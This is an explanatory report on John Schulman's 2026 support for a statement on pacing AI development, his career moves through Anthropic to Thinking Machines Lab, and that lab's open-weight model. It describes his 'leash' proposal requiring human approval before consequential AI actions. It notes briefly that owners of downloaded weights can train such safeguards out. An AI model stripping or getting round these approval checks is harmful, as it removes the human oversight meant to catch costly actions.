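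In a personal comment, Schulman wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Common knowledge matters because a company might be willing to slow down if its rivals did, but that doesn't help unless each company knows the others are willing too. Schulman added that he would like the labs to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

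Schulman still thinks, as he did in 2024, that developers would have to coordinate. But he then saw coordination as something to work out if AGI took everyone by surprise, and he now wants the companies to prepare for it in advance. He has also accepted a role for government. In 2024 he brought up regulation for firms run by AI, but not for the pause.

Schulman didn't call for an immediate slowdown, but some of his peers soon did. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, noted that on the same day OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for slowing capability gains so that risk prevention could keep up. That is close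 to the balance Schulman had wanted between each release's safety and its capability.

Schulman sounded calmer that month when he told Patel that bottlenecks in research and engineering were still preventing "explosive growth in capabilities". This view may be why he had written only of a "possible need".

Others have started to fill the gaps in his 2024 argument. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who hoped for voluntary slowdowns "until shared safety bars are established". This is a better answer to Patel's question about what a pause would wait for, although somebody still has to set the bars. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* describes Anthropic's proposal for checking compliance, a global mechanism loosely modelled on nuclear arms control that would require the leading labs to show credibly that they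 had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic really wanted to slow down.

A company can also pause some of its work without an agreement, as OpenAI did in August. The Deep View called that deliberate pause a first for the company. But a partial pause is a weak test of Schulman's claim, which was about what happens when rivals keep going. Axios reported that the US Treasury Secretary made the same point about countries, saying that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Schulman and Patel didn't mention China when they discussed a pause in 2024.

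By December, Amodei had proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them, including evaluators embedded in AI companies and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Schulman wanted the labs to design mechanisms like a speed limit, though he had hoped they would start without waiting for a law.

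## Why Schulman moved to Anthropic and then to Thinking Machines Lab

Schulman was working for his third AI company when he signed the pacing statement in July 2026. He had left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024, three months after telling Patel that AGI might be two or three years away, and he left Anthropic about five months later. He explained the moves by the work he wanted to do. His explanations hold up fairly well, so the moves are probably weak evidence of what he expected about AGI.

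### The two moves

Both leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people, left in May 2024. Ilya Sutskever later founded Safe Superintelligence, and Jan Leike went to Anthropic (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI dissolved the team and put Schulman in charge of alignment research. Accounts of his title vary, but Wccftech called him "head of alignment" and said the job was to make sure products such as ChatGPT followed a set of values. That description sounds more like the post-training work he was already doing than the research he had just taken over.

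On 5 August 2024, Schulman announced that he was leaving OpenAI in a note to colleagues that he also posted on X. NBC DFW reported that he wanted to deepen his "focus on AI alignment" and return to "hands-on technical work", and that he expected to find "new perspectives" at Anthropic. He said he was not leaving "due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI", and that the company's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area". The American Bazaar printed a longer extract, in which he called the decision "a personal one".

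Schulman said much less about the second move. Anthropic confirmed his departure on 5 February 2025. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said he was "sad to see John go" but supported his decision to pursue new opportunities, according to Reuters' *John Schulman leaves AI startup Anthropic* (2025). Schulman then wrote on X that he had left the week before, which puts his last day around the end of January. He praised the "stimulating research environment and the kind and talented people" at Anthropic (The Decoder, *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman's brief stint at Anthropic comes to an end*), but said he had found another opportunity "extremely compelling".

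Schulman left Anthropic for Mira Murati's startup, which had not yet announced a name. Goldman (2025) broke the news on 6 February in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup after brief stint*, and wrote that Schulman's reason for leaving Anthropic so soon was unclear. Schulman did not answer Goldman's request for comment. On 18 February the startup introduced itself as Thinking Machines Lab, with Schulman as chief scientist and Barret Zoph, a former vice president of research at OpenAI, as chief technology officer. Fortune (2025) counted at least seven former OpenAI employees among the startup's 29 staff.

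### Worry about safety at OpenAI

The press mostly treated Schulman's move to Anthropic as another in a series of departures from OpenAI, which Fortune called part of a wider exodus. NBC DFW followed his denial by noting that both superalignment leaders had left that year. The Decoder's *John Schulman, OpenAI co-founder and key ChatGPT developer, leaves for Anthropic* pointed out that he would be reunited with Leike, who had heavily criticized OpenAI's safety practices. Futurism described him as another AI safety scientist leaving the company. That label fits him poorly, because he had spent most of his nine years at OpenAI on reinforcement learning and post-training, although he had also co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016.

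Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic, a company with a stronger reputation for safety, as we would expect if worry about safety drove him out. The timing fits too, because he had just spent almost three months leading OpenAI's alignment research.

His denial counts against this explanation, though it's hard to say by how much, because people who leave a company have good reasons to be polite about it, especially if they cofounded it. But Schulman could have been polite without raising the subject. Instead, he praised OpenAI's leaders on the point where others were attacking them. Leike had complained publicly when he left as head of alignment a few months earlier, so Schulman had a precedent for doing the same.

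Schulman denied only that OpenAI gave alignment research too little support. He could have been satisfied with that support and still worried about how fast the company was releasing models, or thought that Anthropic's researchers had better ideas.

Concern about safety may have contributed to Schulman's first move, but the second needs a different explanation. Someone who had left OpenAI because it was unsafe would not obviously leave Anthropic within months to work for the person who had been OpenAI's chief technology officer until September 2024. Thinking Machines Lab also did not present itself mainly as a safer alternative. It introduced itself by complaining that knowledge of how to train the best systems was concentrated in a few labs, and that people found those systems hard to adapt to their own needs and values.

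### Short timelines

Schulman's forecasts don't explain his moves well, because his forecasts were much the same while he was still at OpenAI. In 2022 he already expected AI to outperform people at most jobs in about five years, and he stayed at OpenAI for roughly two more years.

It's also unclear whether expecting AGI soon should make someone more likely to change companies. A researcher who expects AGI within three years might hurry to the company that seems most likely to handle it well, or might refuse to leave a company that is about to build it, because influence over its decisions and shares in it would be most valuable then. By the second line of reasoning, a cofounder's departure is a sign that AGI is not close.

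An invented example shows how little a job move can reveal. Imagine 200 senior researchers, of whom 100 have short timelines and 100 have long ones. In one year, 30 of those with short timelines change companies, as do 20 of those with long timelines. The move is therefore 1.5 times as likely for someone with a short timeline. Of the 50 people who moved, 30 have short timelines, so learning that a researcher moved should raise the probability that this person has a short timeline from 50% to 60%. The general rule is

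odds after the move = odds before × P(move, if short timeline) / P(move, if long timeline)

which here gives 1 × 1.5, or 60 to 40. That is still close to a coin toss.

Schulman's second move, by contrast, probably suggests a longer timeline. A new AI company has to hire people, secure computing power and train a model before it has much influence. In July 2026, 17 months after its launch, Thinking Machines released the first model it had trained from scratch. Someone who thought AGI would probably arrive by 2026 or 2027 would have spent most of the remaining time catching up. If someone with a long timeline is 1.5 times as likely to make such a move as someone with a short one, the second move exactly cancels the evidence from the first and returns the odds to even.

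The true ratios could be larger, but nobody has a good way to measure them for one person. Schulman's spoken estimates are vague, but they are still much better evidence of his timeline than his choice of employer.

### Hands-on research and familiar colleagues

By mid-2024 Schulman was running post-training, and OpenAI had just given him a second field to lead. Three months later he said he wanted to get back to technical work. That is enough to explain why he left, although he could have asked OpenAI for a smaller job.

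If Schulman meant what he said about wanting hands-on work, we would expect him to have done some after he moved. "Chief scientist" is a senior title, but at a company of 29 people it probably left him time for research. His December 2025 interview with Cursor suggests that it did. According to TeamDay, he was still thinking about fairly detailed technical questions. For instance, he expected value functions, which estimate partway through a task how well it is likely to turn out, to return to the training of language models. These estimates matter little when a task takes a minute, but when a model works for days before it receives a reward, they help identify which steps were useful.

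In his 2024 note, Schulman also gave as a reason the chance to do research "alongside people deeply engaged with the topics I'm most interested in". In both moves he joined former colleagues, first Leike at Anthropic and then Murati and Zoph at Thinking Machines Lab.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Former OpenAI employees founded both Anthropic and Thinking Machines, so a senior researcher leaving OpenAI in those years would have found it hard to avoid old colleagues. Schulman also praised the people at Anthropic when he left, so wanting to work with people he liked doesn't explain his departure.

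### The chance to build a new institution

The dates are the best evidence for this explanation. Murati left OpenAI in September 2024, the month after Schulman announced his departure, and Goldman cites reports that by October she was in talks to raise over $100 million. Her company was therefore not yet an option when Schulman chose Anthropic. He may have been happy at Anthropic and still have preferred the new offer when it came, which is roughly what he wrote on X.

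At Thinking Machines, Schulman could help decide what kind of company it would be. Anthropic couldn't have offered him that, because other people had already settled it there. Anthropic was already a major competitor to OpenAI, with annualized revenue that Reuters put at about $875 million. Contrary Research lists Schulman as one of six founders of Thinking Machines, with Murati, Zoph, Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz.

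Schulman clearly cares about how research organizations work, as someone who joined for this reason should. In the Cursor interview he recalled early OpenAI as "rag tag, maybe even like an academic group", where one to three people would follow their own taste until they had a paper or a blog post. He had seen some managers succeed by reading all of their team's code, and others succeed as little more than sounding boards. TeamDay takes him to mean that close management suits execution and looser management suits exploration. According to TeamDay's summary, he also described a problem for new labs, which must reproduce what their rivals can already do while making room for exploratory work, because that culture is hard to add later.

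He made these remarks ten months after he joined, so they may reflect what he learned on the job as much as why he took it. TeamDay's page is also a rough source, and it mistakenly attributes the interview to Patel.

His conduct in 2026 is somewhat better evidence. In January Zoph and Metz left Thinking Machines and returned to OpenAI. Schulman stayed, and he was still chief scientist when Patel introduced him on the podcast in September. By then he had been there for about 19 months, more than three times as long as he spent at Anthropic. A founder may have financial reasons to stay. But if he had come mainly for the people, he would have had an obvious reason to reconsider when two of his five cofounders left for his old employer.

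The wish to build an institution doesn't explain the first move, since Anthropic was well established by 2024. The two moves probably had different causes. Schulman left OpenAI to do alignment research and less management, and he may also have had unspoken doubts about the company. He left Anthropic because former colleagues offered him the chance to help start a company.

### What he has worked on since

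Schulman continued to work on alignment after he left Anthropic. With four others, he coauthored *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025). The team generated situations in which a model cannot satisfy two legitimate principles at once, and gave them to twelve leading models. The models' responses diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases, and strong disagreement tended to occur where a developer's written rules were contradictory or vague. The project follows naturally from the Model Spec, the document on model behavior that his team prepared at OpenAI. Some of his coauthors worked at Anthropic, so the project may have grown out of his months there.

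Most of what Thinking Machines has released concerns customizing AI models. Its first product, Tinker, is a service for fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data. The customer chooses the data and the training algorithm, and Tinker runs the job across many processors, keeps them synchronized and recovers from failures. According to daily.dev, Tinker is meant for researchers who want to run post-training algorithms without managing the hardware. In effect, it lets outsiders do the kind of work that Schulman led at OpenAI.

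The company then released its own model on 15 July 2026. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes a model with 975 billion parameters, of which about 4% are active at a time. Anyone can download the parameters and change them.

That month, Thinking Machines Lab also explained its reasoning in *The Future Worth Building Is Human*. The company argues that AI has to learn where work happens, because most work depends on knowledge that nobody has written down and that keeps changing. A shopkeeper rearranging a display, for example, uses know-how that changes with each week's sales. AI can advance quickly on its own in chess and mathematics, the company says, because the goal is easy to state and no information is hidden.

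The company applies the same reasoning to values. If a few labs decide how every AI behaves, whoever takes control of those labs gains enormous power. Even a well-meaning lab passes its model's character on to later models, since it uses each flagship model to produce training data and rewards for the next. The company thinks written instructions can't fix this because they change a model's surface behavior but not its deeper habits. A model whose core behavior changed with every instruction would be easy to attack. Thinking Machines concludes that people need to be able to train the model itself.

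A company that sells customization has an obvious interest in this conclusion. The statement also has no named author, so it may not all be Schulman's opinion. But its central idea is close to what he told Patel in 2024, before the company existed. He said he wanted models to be mostly an extension of people's will, and the company's mission is to build AI that "extends human will and judgment".

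Schulman's 2024 and 2026 versions differ greatly in who sets the limits. In 2024 he described a model that would do what users wanted within rules OpenAI would write. In the 2026 version, users can change much of the model themselves.

His interest in human control also predates both moves. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Schulman (2023) proposed a "leash" that would require an AI to get a person's approval before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just click "okay", so the AI might need to teach them the background and even quiz them. The model would enforce the rule on itself. Schulman thought this was feasible with the alignment methods of the time and immediately useful against phishing.

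He called the idea "deeply flawed". He said companies would want to remove the leash because it slowed them down, and he worried even more that regulators would use it to protect jobs. As an example, he said New York's subway still has conductors because their union lobbied for them.

The talk shows that Schulman didn't adopt the theme of human control to suit his new employer. It doesn't explain why he chose that employer, because he could have worked on keeping models on a leash at OpenAI or Anthropic too. That work would have been easier there in one respect, because anyone who downloads Inkling can try to train such a restraint out of it. Thinking Machines acknowledges that people can use the power to reshape a model for harm, and says it is pursuing research on safer models "without taking away ownership". It doesn't say how it would prevent an owner from removing the safeguards.
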